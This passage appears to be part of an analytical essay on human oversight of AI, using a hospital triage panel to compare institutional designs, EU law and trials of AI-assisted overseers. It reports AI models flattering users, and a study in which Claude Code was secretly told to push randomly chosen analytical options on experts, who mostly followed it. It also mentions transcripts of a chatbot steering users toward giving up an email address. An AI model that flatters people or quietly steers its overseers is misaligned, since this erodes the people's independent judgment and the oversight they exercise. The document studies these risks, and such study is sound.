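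But a tool can only compare the system with a standard someone has given it. If the hospital's specification allows frail patients to wait six hours, a program that checks the rankings against that specification will report no error. Ghanem therefore leaves three tasks to people even when machines do the checking: deciding what the system should do, answering for the results, and stopping the system as a last resort. None of these requires approving every ranking, and the nurse could do all three without being the best on the panel at detecting errors.

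## The case for dividing oversight among institutions

The five panel members disagree partly because the hospital has given each of them three jobs to do with a single vote. They have to decide which harms are tolerable, estimate how often the ranking system causes those harms, and judge how far to trust the developer's evidence. Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be bad at another or have no right to do it alone.

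Advocates of dividing oversight think the hospital should stop looking for the best overseer and give the jobs to different bodies. Legitimacy would then depend on the whole arrangement rather than on any one person's mental ability. Cities already run their finances in much this way, with elected councillors deciding what to spend money on and outside auditors checking the books. Being better at arithmetic doesn't entitle an auditor to set the budget, and councillors who can't audit still get to vote on it.

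### Citizens choose aims, experts choose means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended such a division for whole democracies. As *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019) describes it, citizens choose society's aims as equals, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve them. These aims include rights, outcomes, and the trade-offs between them. Citizens must settle them precisely enough to guide policy, so if they ask for short waits and safe care, they must also indicate how much of one to give up for the other.

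Christiano accepts that some people think better than others about what a society should aim at. But he argues that a pluralistic society has no uncontroversial way to identify them, a worry close to Estlund's acceptability requirement. To choose the means to those aims well, however, citizens would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science, according to the summary of his view in *values only voting* (2017).

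Suppose the hospital replaced its panel with two bodies. A patients' assembly, in which each member has one vote, decides that in every age group, the system may put at most 2% of the patients who turn out to be dangerously ill in the bottom third of the queue. A technical team then checks the 40,000 records with whatever tools it likes. It finds 2,000 dangerously ill patients, of whom the system put 30 (1.5%) in the bottom third. But 400 of the 2,000 were over 80, and the system put 16 of those (4%) in the bottom third, so the system fails the assembly's standard.

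The panel reached the same result by three votes to two. With oversight divided, the developer also knows what to fix, and nobody has to decide whether the nurse's vote should count for less than the engineer's. The assistant the physician uses gives her no extra say over the standard. If it makes her count more accurate, it also benefits the assembly members who don't have one.

The assembly still has to know that the team is working towards its standard. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, describes four mechanisms that Christiano relies on for this:

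- *Solidarity.* Citizens have some reason to trust experts who share their background and aims.
- *Overlapping understanding.* Many people understand part of what an expert knows, and they can monitor that part.
- *Competition.* Experts with different political views look for evidence that their rivals have ignored.
- *Sanctions.* Experts who are careless or unfaithful lose credibility, support and posts.

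The nurse is an example of overlapping understanding, since he knows enough medicine to question the physician and enough about patients' lives to explain her answer to the assembly. But AI assistants could weaken two of these mechanisms. Rival experts compete less if they all consult the same model, and a colleague who depends on that model for his partial understanding may not notice when its answers mislead the expert.

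Prijić-Samaržija broadly agrees with Christiano but worries about deference. Someone who accepts a conclusion she can't assess, merely because a reliable process produced it, seems to trust blindly, and it is unclear why she should have to obey. Prijić-Samaržija therefore wants citizens to have evidence that the process is reliable, such as the experts' records and the safeguards against deception. A patient representative, for example, should be able to see how accurate the team's past estimates were without needing to follow its statistics.

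Christiano also thinks citizenship involves more than choosing aims. People have little control if they set aims but have no idea whether anyone is pursuing them. They need information to be reasonably confident that someone is, and affluent and educated people tend to have more of it. Dividing the work may therefore only move the inequality between augmented and unaugmented people, because assembly members with good assistants would find it easier to notice that the hospital was ignoring the standard. As a remedy, Christiano proposes giving workers more of a voice in their firms, through unions or direct participation, which he argues would also make them more effective citizens. A patients' association with its own analyst might do something similar at the hospital.

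### Electing the overseers

Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, doubt that citizens can direct officials as closely as Christiano's division requires. They think elected representatives do rule over everyone else, and they defend this as a form of epistocracy that avoids the usual objections, because elections can produce competent rulers without people first having to agree on who is competent.

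One reason is that holding office can lead people to make better decisions. A representative is far more likely than an ordinary voter to cast a deciding vote, so she has more reason to study the question. Wanting to keep her post also gives her a reason to use her power for the public's benefit. Landa and Pevnick think both incentives are necessary. Without accountability, a representative would be more tempted to use her power for herself, and accountability does little when so many people share a decision that nobody can tell who was responsible.

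Elections can also select better officials over time, because voters can remove those who perform badly. Landa and Pevnick answer the demographic objection in the same way. If elected officials share a hidden bias that leads to worse results, voters can replace them, whereas a fixed class of educated rulers would stay in power. Landa and Pevnick think well-designed institutions could achieve this, but admit that many existing democracies fall well short of it.

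Landa and Pevnick's account would suit the hospital because voters would not have to decide whether augmentation improves judgment. If patients elected overseers for fixed terms, each overseer could choose whether to use an assistant, and the voters would judge the results. Landa and Pevnick point out that it is easier to see that the economy is doing badly than to know how to fix it.

The results of AI oversight are often harder to see than a recession, though. If a woman dies after six hours in an emergency waiting room, her family can't tell whether the AI triage system ranked her wrongly or the department was full. Voters could judge the overseers only if someone published comparisons between the system's rankings and patients' outcomes. If the overseers produced those figures, voters would depend on them to report their own failures. Elections also correct mistakes slowly, which is a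 serious weakness if an AI system can do great harm before the next vote.

### When aims and means overlap

Landa and Pevnick make two objections to separating aims from means. The first is that citizens can't easily tell whether officials are pursuing the aims they were given. Suppose voters tell a representative to reduce wealth differences between racial groups as far as possible. She narrows the gap and claims nobody could have done more. Voters would need considerable expertise to know whether that is true or whether she held back to pursue an aim of her own.

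Their other objection is that people disagree about what counts as a means. Suppose citizens tell legislators to minimise the loss of innocent life, and the legislators respond by banning both private handguns and abortion. Many citizens would be outraged, because they regard the right to bear arms or to control their reproductive lives as an end in itself. Citizens could prevent such surprises only by ranking all their ends in advance, which would be about as demanding as making policy themselves.

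The hospital's technical team would soon face the same difficulty, because it has to define "dangerously ill". If it counts patients who later went into intensive care, it will leave out frail patients whom doctors decided not to send there. If it counts patients who died within a month, it will include some whom faster treatment could not have saved. This seemingly technical choice could decide whether the system passes the test for people over 80.

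Even a numerical standard can leave a question of value open. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss an AI system that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider treats the results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test. An overseer might still reasonably think the selection was fair. The test also does not settle the legal question, since European courts have relied more on context than on statistics when deciding what counts as discrimination.

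Giving each problem to a separate body has another drawback. Landa and Pevnick note that policies compete for the same budget, depend on one another, and may all disadvantage the same group. An assembly concerned only with triage might demand an extra nurse on every shift without knowing that the money would come from the dialysis ward. Some general body, such as the hospital's board, would have to consider both.

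A rough separation can still help, even though these objections rule out a clean one. The technical team could report its results under several definitions of dangerous illness and let the assembly choose among them whenever the choice affects who waits. The team would still decide which definitions to present, so the hospital might also let the nurse, or anyone else who was worried, send a technical decision back to the assembly. This would take longer than a single vote and work badly in an emergency.

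### Oversight as a set of relationships

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, also looks beyond the individual overseer, but focuses more on how people work together than on their formal powers. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing depends on networks of social interaction. If so, an overseer's skill depends on her relationships with other professionals, developers and the people her decisions affect, so it does not transfer unchanged from one workplace to another.

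Banks expects AI to weaken relationships among professionals. Someone with a precise risk score or a fluent draft has less reason to ask a colleague for advice, and may become less tolerant of criticism over time. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred and trusted the models that affirmed them. A physician who used to argue with a nurse about older patients might instead get easy agreement from an AI assistant.

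She also wants professionals and developers to work together more closely, which implies that giving the nurse a vote would not be enough if he and the engineer never spoke. Professionals can help choose and correct data, monitor models and explain outputs. Developers can learn how a workplace operates by observing it as well as consulting individual experts.

This is in some tension with independence, because working with the developer may make the nurse more skilled but may also lead him to share its assumptions. Banks's evidence is also indirect. It shows that people like models that agree with them, but it doesn't show that hospitals with such models oversee AI worse.

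### Treating the human and the AI as one unit

A more radical proposal would drop the distinction between overseer and assistant. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that a human and an AI should form a "symbiotic cognitive unit" in which each constrains the other. The human sets goals and makes value judgments, and the AI contributes pattern recognition and large-scale inference. They think safety depends on how well the two regulate each other, so designers should assess the whole unit instead of trying to control the AI from outside.

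Their main reason is that AI affects people's thinking before they start to deliberate. It selects what they see, frames the options and prompts them to decide. A supervisor who believes she is judging the system from outside may therefore have formed her judgment partly with its help. One reply is that good design can keep human supervisors in control, but Gutoreva and colleagues argue that this no longer works when AI systems carry out long tasks and change the strategies people would use to supervise them.

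They warn of deskilling and of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgment to AI without reflection. They want systems to show their sources, express uncertainty and prompt users to check important answers. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework.

If the physician and her assistant become one judging unit, someone outside the unit still has to check it. The assistant may share the ranking system's blind spots, and the physician may have adapted to the assistant, so their agreement would be poor evidence that either is right. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest two measures of how closely a person and an AI are coupled: how much information their decisions share, and how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. Neither measure would reveal a mistake that both had made. To find one, the hospital would need patient outcomes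 or a judge outside the unit.

A defender could reply that many other units could check the physician and her assistant. That might work if those units used different models or none, but it would restore the external control that the proposal was supposed to replace. The proposal is more convincing as advice on how an assisted overseer should work than as a plan for oversight as a whole.

Accountability is another difficulty. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) argues that humans must keep the authority to evaluate results even if AI becomes very reliable, because AI can't be accountable in their place. A hospital can demand an explanation from a physician and dismiss her if she was negligent, but it can't do the same to a unit that is half software. Gutoreva and colleagues agree that responsibility should stay with humans but recognise that it may become hard to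 tell who is responsible.

### What European law requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing a high-risk system between the provider, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so both articles would probably cover the hospital's ranking system.

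As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act should not place the duty concerning automation bias on the provider alone. The provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions, but the deployer has more control over tiredness, workload, training and the working environment, which also contribute to automation bias. If the provider displays a warning but the hospital gives a nurse twenty seconds to confirm each ranking, the warning will do little good. They argue that deployers should share the duty, because Article 14 should guide what counts as competence, training and support under Article 26.

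They also argue that a warning shouldn't be enough to satisfy the law, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Enforcing this would be difficult because a single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, and often nobody would know what the unbiased decision should have been. Repeating the oversight process as an experiment would be expensive. In practice, a court would probably rely on experts who had reviewed the records, for example to see whether an overseer approved cases too quickly to have read them.

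Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against overreliance could make people reject correct outputs too often, which might harm patients or applicants. They suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias could still make sense if lawmakers prefer some human error to a shift of power towards machines. They recommend that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

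The Act's coverage also has a gap. A provider may decide for itself that a system on the list is not high-risk because it only supports a human decision in certain ways. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people can rely too heavily on such a system too, but the duty to make them aware of automation bias would not apply to it.

### When a human decision is still automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person consents. An organisation might hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each decision.

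The EU's highest court made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the ruling, a loan decision can count as automated if the score was decisive, even if a bank employee had the power to decide differently. They conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Similarly, a hospital's triage decisions might still count as automated even if a nurse confirms every ranking, if the rankings in fact determine who waits.

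The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve flawed assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It offers the list as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law. They include the assumptions that no decision is automated if a human supervises the system, that overseers have the authority and the means to overrule the system, that humans and machines always work better together, and that oversight can compensate for a defective system.

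Several of its examples show that an overseer's intelligence can matter little. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A drug or an AI assistant might have helped the advisers read files faster, but it would not have removed their managers' restrictions. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a system that compared tax and welfare records and generated debt notices. Many employees issued the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

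The EDPS also describes Laux's proposals for "institutionalised distrust", which assume that overseers may be wrong, biased or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify using a system, limit or rotate overseers' terms, involve several people in decisions and give each body a narrow mandate. People affected could go to court. Organisations would also have to disclose whether human oversight itself relied on AI and, if so, which data and methods it used. That disclosure would have helped the patient representatives, who could have asked whether the physician's AI assistant and the ranking system came from the same developer.

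### Rules in Asia, and the overseer's own use of AI

Other countries have begun to regulate oversight, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety and transparency duties on operators of high-impact AI. Malaysia has proposed a right to review by competent people with the power to reject the AI's decision.

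Vietnam's AI law, in effect since March 2026, forbids obstructing or disabling the mechanisms for human control of AI. The World Economic Forum commentary suggests that a company might break this law by letting its staff's judgment decline through overreliance on AI. That is a broad reading, because neglecting a skill is different from obstructing its use.

The European provisions neither require nor forbid overseers to use an AI assistant, and none expressly mentions one. The World Economic Forum doesn't describe any such rule in the Asian measures. Article 14 of the AI Act does refer to "interpretation tools", some of which may use AI, and an assistant could count as part of the support that Article 26 requires. The physician and the nurse could therefore both qualify as overseers if they had enough competence, training and authority.

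The law's omission matters most where it requires more than one overseer. With some exceptions, Article 14 prohibits acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a match from a street camera, unless at least two people have separately verified it. Two officers who checked the match separately but used the same AI assistant might comply with the wording and still make the same mistake. A mixed panel would be a better safeguard, but the article does not require one.

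### Whether the public accepts AI-assisted decisions

People may not accept an arrangement even if it is lawful and well designed. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Starke and Lünich used an online experiment with 572 participants to compare policymaking by the existing EU institutions, by an automated system alone, and by the two together. Participants considered the existing institutions the most democratic, but they rated the combined arrangement about as legitimate in how it reached decisions and in the policies it produced. They tended to regard the automated system alone as illegitimate.

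This suggests that people may accept AI assistance as long as institutions they recognise keep a real part in the decision, which fits the case for dividing the work. However, participants had never lived under the arrangement they were judging, and the experiment did not compare overseers who use AI with overseers who refuse it. People might be less accepting if they learned that an AI system and the official who checks it relied on the same company's model.

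## Do assisted overseers judge better?

The competence position depends more on this question than rival positions do. If the physician judges no better with her assistant than without it, the assistant gives her no claim to extra weight. Estlund would defend the nurse's equal vote even if the assistant improved the physician's judgment, although he admits a very large gap would be hard to ignore. People who value independence can accept that assistance raises accuracy and still want one overseer who works without it. A hospital that divides the work can let its technical team use whatever proves most accurate.

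### Better than the person, or better than the AI?

Most trials compare people who have an AI assistant with people who don't. Suppose an assistant is right 88% of the time and an unaided person 75%. Someone who copies every answer without reading it will score 88%, and the trial will show a gain of 13 percentage points. In a hospital, patients would benefit from that gain, but the hospital could get it by asking the assistant directly. The person improves accuracy only if the person and the assistant together are right more often than the assistant alone.

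If the physician's vote should count for more because the physician is more accurate, and the assistant alone is more accurate than the physician using it, then by the same argument the extra weight should go to the assistant. A supporter could reply that only a person can answer for the decision. That is a good reason to keep a physician on the panel, but the nurse can answer for a decision too, so it doesn't justify giving the physician's vote more weight than the nurse's.

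On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of their two members alone in the 106 studies pooled by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, as *READY or Not* (2026) reports. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the review also found pairs more likely to succeed when the human was the better judge to begin with, or when the AI did only part of the task. Those experiments predate today's models, so newer trials are a better guide to how large the gains are now.

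### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a real oversight task, checking the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for its users. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference answers. The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

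The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for online workers without its help. Taking a majority vote among several workers raised their accuracy to 80.6% or 84.7% (the paper gives both figures), still below the AI's.

But the AI did much worse when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, better than either achieved alone. Nobody had become a better judge, so the gain came entirely from dividing the work. (It may be slightly flattering, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result.)

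They then tested whether people judged the uncertain sentences better when they could see some of the AI's work. Seeing it could easily have made their judgments worse, because the AI was the weaker judge of these sentences. One group of workers had no help, and nine groups saw different parts of the AI's output. The table compares the main forms of assistance with no assistance.

| What the workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
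|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations ("evidence") | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided) |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
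| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts ("debate") | No clear change | No clear change |

Unaided workers were right on 67.3% of the uncertain sentences. Evidence alone raised this to 73.3%, and it was the only form of help that produced a statistically significant improvement overall.

A likely explanation is that a quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, and the worker still has to reach a conclusion herself. If the AI adds its reasoning and a verdict, accepting the finished argument takes her less effort than checking it. Workers who saw all three were right on 69.8% of the uncertain sentences. Since they scored 86% where the AI was right, they must have scored only about 45% where it was wrong, well below the 61.5% that people scored without help. This loss nearly cancelled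 out the gain on the sentences the AI got right.

It is less certain that evidence alone is the best form of help. It did significantly better than verdicts with confidence and better than debate, but not better than the other forms. When researchers compare nine kinds of assistance with none, one modest success (*p* = 0.023) may be partly due to chance.

In a further round, the researchers collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take majority votes. Those votes were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3% to 91.3%. This was the study's best result, higher than either the human or the AI alone. However, workers from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the rise.

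By the time the researchers returned to the same pool of workers, practice had raised unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the uncertain sentences it was 74.1%, slightly higher than less practised workers had achieved with evidence. Evidence no longer gave a clear benefit, and seeing the AI's whole output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI still worked, with 90.3% accuracy.

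Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target", because help that suits a novice can hold back someone with more skill. The benefit of evidence may also have been smaller than it first appeared. Either way, the hospital might gain as much by letting the nurse practise on cases with known outcomes as by persuading him to use an assistant.

### A higher average with fewer errors caught

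The workers who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict also show why average accuracy can mislead. They were slightly more accurate on average than unaided workers but much worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. A more accurate AI would raise their average further. If it were right on 950 sentences out of 1,000, and people kept the same success rates as in the experiment, their overall accuracy would be about 71% without help and 84% with it. But with help they would correct about 22 of the AI's 50 mistakes, compared with 31 without it.

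That would be a good tradeoff in many jobs, but a bad one for an overseer whose main purpose is to catch the AI's mistakes. A hospital that looked only at the average would wrongly think its oversight had improved.

Splitting the results by whether the assistant was right still groups together two kinds of mistake that a trial of oversight should count separately. A fact-checking assistant can reject a true sentence or pass a false one. The physician's assistant might question a good ranking, which wastes a few minutes, or pass one that leaves a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue.

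### When the AI's confidence gives no warning

Fact-checking suited the DeepMind method because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar method on 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required reading long documents or knowing graduate-level science, and others required judging whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The AI judge was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the human judges were again online workers.

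On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of dividing the questions between them reached 69.3%, far above the workers alone but only 0.4 points above the AI. The study was much too small to distinguish that 0.4-point difference from chance. The workers were right and the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division would have reached only about 78%.

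Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Workers saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the 37.7% the AI scored alone.

Almost all of the reliable gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where human accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it had answered wrongly, human accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be chance. Assistance therefore had no clear effect here on how well people caught the AI's errors, whereas DeepMind's fuller outputs had made people worse at catching them. One weakness of the comparison is that the "unaided" workers could consult the internet and even other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI entirely.

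The transcripts of suspicious behaviour are closest to the work of an AI overseer. On these, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence couldn't be used to decide which transcripts needed a human. But in one set, people noticed when a chatbot was steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI judge was better at noticing dangerous links. Xu and colleagues suggest sending each kind of threat to whichever judge is better at it, although someone would first have to recognise the kind of threat.

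Another form of help got none of the 17 suspicious-behaviour transcripts in this test right. The AI broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was sure of and passed the rest to a person. For a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An overseer with this kind of help could answer every question correctly and still miss the problem, because the AI had left out the question that mattered.

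### Physicians and programmers

Online workers may be a poor guide to how professionals use AI. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which did not exceed the AI's own accuracy. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at each question twice.

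In 48 cases the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of them. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one of the AI's sources supported its answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so the sources may not have caused the difference. But the result fits the DeepMind study. Evidence seems to help when people have to draw their own conclusion from it, but it can do harm when it makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

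Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found almost the opposite fault. They asked 101 American physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician worked on some cases with conventional resources, some with the model GPT-5.4 and some with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but the leading models alone still wrote better ones. The physicians who used GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case, and they often left out good advice it gave them.

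If the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than either the physicians' or the AI's, so the physicians knew things the AI had missed. This is encouraging for the competence position, but it shows what assisted physicians could have achieved, not what they did achieve. The task also rewards completeness, since most of the severe errors were omissions. An overseer who must either approve or reject a system can't improve her answer by combining two lists.

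Earlier trials of physicians had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis. In their 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. None of the three trials showed that a physician with AI reliably beats the AI alone.

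The evidence from programming is weaker but closer to oversight, because reviewing code means looking for someone else's mistakes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems than developers without them, but did not find a larger number of serious problems or save time. A hospital that counted the problems its overseers reported without considering severity would see such a result as progress. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without AI solved more debugging tasks correctly and fewer incorrectly than those with it, although the paper warns against concluding from this alone that AI makes debugging worse.

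### Debates and critics

An overseer who hears from only one assistant has nobody to point out that assistant's mistakes. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This is meant to make a false claim harder to defend, because an equally capable opponent is trying to expose it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested whether AI assistance helped people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. A single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time left accuracy roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). When that adviser argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. After debates, people did about as well as AI judges without special instructions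 (69.8%), but worse than AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs (78.5%).

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again gave no benefit. People started below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. AI judges without such a belief scored between about 85% and 93% before they read any debate. The comparison is rough, but these AI judges were almost certainly more accurate alone than people were with debate.

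Carro and colleagues also combined individual judgments into group decisions, which bears on Mulligan's proposal to weight votes by competence. After a debate, individual judges were right about 61% of the time, a simple majority 62.5%, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence 65.3%. Differences this small could be chance. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

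A physician's real assistant should be right far more often than the single advisers in these experiments, so their poor results don't mean that a real assistant would be useless. Debate doesn't always help either. In the DeepMind study, workers who saw two opposing cases scored 64.9%, slightly below those with no help, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which short debates between humans did not significantly improve judges' answers about a text. Work that followed those experiments got better results with strong human debaters, but not with GPT-4.

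AI critics, which point out flaws instead of arguing for one side, have shown the same limit as other assistants. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### A trial that would settle the question

A hospital could run a more decisive trial by randomly assigning experienced triage staff to work with or without an assistant. Both groups would have the same time, and the assistant would also run alone on the same cases. These would include dangerous rankings that the assistant had caught before and others it had missed. The hospital would then compare how many of each kind the two groups and the assistant alone found at the same rate of false alarms. It would repeat the test after several months of practice.

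The factual premise of the competence position would hold, at least for triage, if assisted staff found more dangerous rankings than both unaided staff and the assistant alone, and did no worse than unaided staff on those the assistant had missed. If they did better than only the unaided staff, the hospital would have a good reason to use the assistant but no reason to give its users more votes. If unaided staff were better at finding the dangerous rankings the assistant had missed, the hospital should keep some unaided staff even if their average performance was lower.

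Asking overseers how well they were doing couldn't replace this trial. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure.

None of the existing trials meets all these conditions. One obstacle is that dangerous errors are rare. If one ranking in a hundred is dangerous, a thousand cases contain only about ten, too few to tell a skilled overseer from a lucky one. The hospital could plant more, but planted errors may be easier to spot than those the system makes. The result would also go out of date. A new version of the ranking system or the assistant could make different mistakes, and the same help stopped helping the DeepMind workers once they had some practice.

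## Do assisted overseers defer to the AI?

How much an assistant weakens a panel depends on *c*, the chance that an overseer defers to it. In the earlier illustration, where the assistant shared all of the ranking system's errors, the physician judged worse than someone with no assistant if she deferred more than a quarter of the time. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that professionals can defer much more often than that, although some also ignore an AI that is right.

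### An agent with randomly assigned preferences

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand their work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this by giving 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of estimating an intervention's effect) the records of a fictional farming cooperative, which subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join. The specialists worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much the service raised productivity and then recommend either extending it to all farms or closing it.

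Each analyst faced four analytical decisions along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms' results after adjusting for differences between them, or to compare how much their results changed over time
- whether the estimate should cover every member farm or only those that had enrolled
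- whether large farms should count for more, or every farm the same

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. The fifth decision was the recommendation itself.

For each decision by each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

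On the four analytical decisions, the analysts matched the coin flip 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the agent. The table gives the four effects the researchers had preregistered.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's preference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | +72 percentage points | below 0.001 |
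| Switching sides on an analytical decision after taking one | +53 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| Making a particular final recommendation | +17 percentage points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that didn't fit the analyst's own estimate | +23 percentage points | 0.110 |

The 72-point difference follows directly from the 86% figure, since analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative. If no analyst chose an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions, and the other 28% would have been the same whichever option the agent favoured.

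The effect on switching is closest to *c*, because it concerns analysts who had already taken a side. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch sides if the agent disagreed than if it agreed, so they must have switched in at least about half of the disagreements. In the earlier table of paired overseers, *c* = 0.5 was the worst row. But the physician might defer less on a question with a right answer that she can check, so I wouldn't apply the number directly to the hospital.

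The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. A difference of 17 points means that people followed the agent a little under 60% of the time, and with 50 people it could plausibly be chance. There is also no clear evidence that the agent led people to make recommendations inconsistent with their own numbers.

However, the agent had already influenced the numbers. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%. A different measure or method can move an estimate across that threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An overseer who casts the final vote herself but lets an assistant choose how to count the patients may therefore have given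 it more influence over the decision than she realises.

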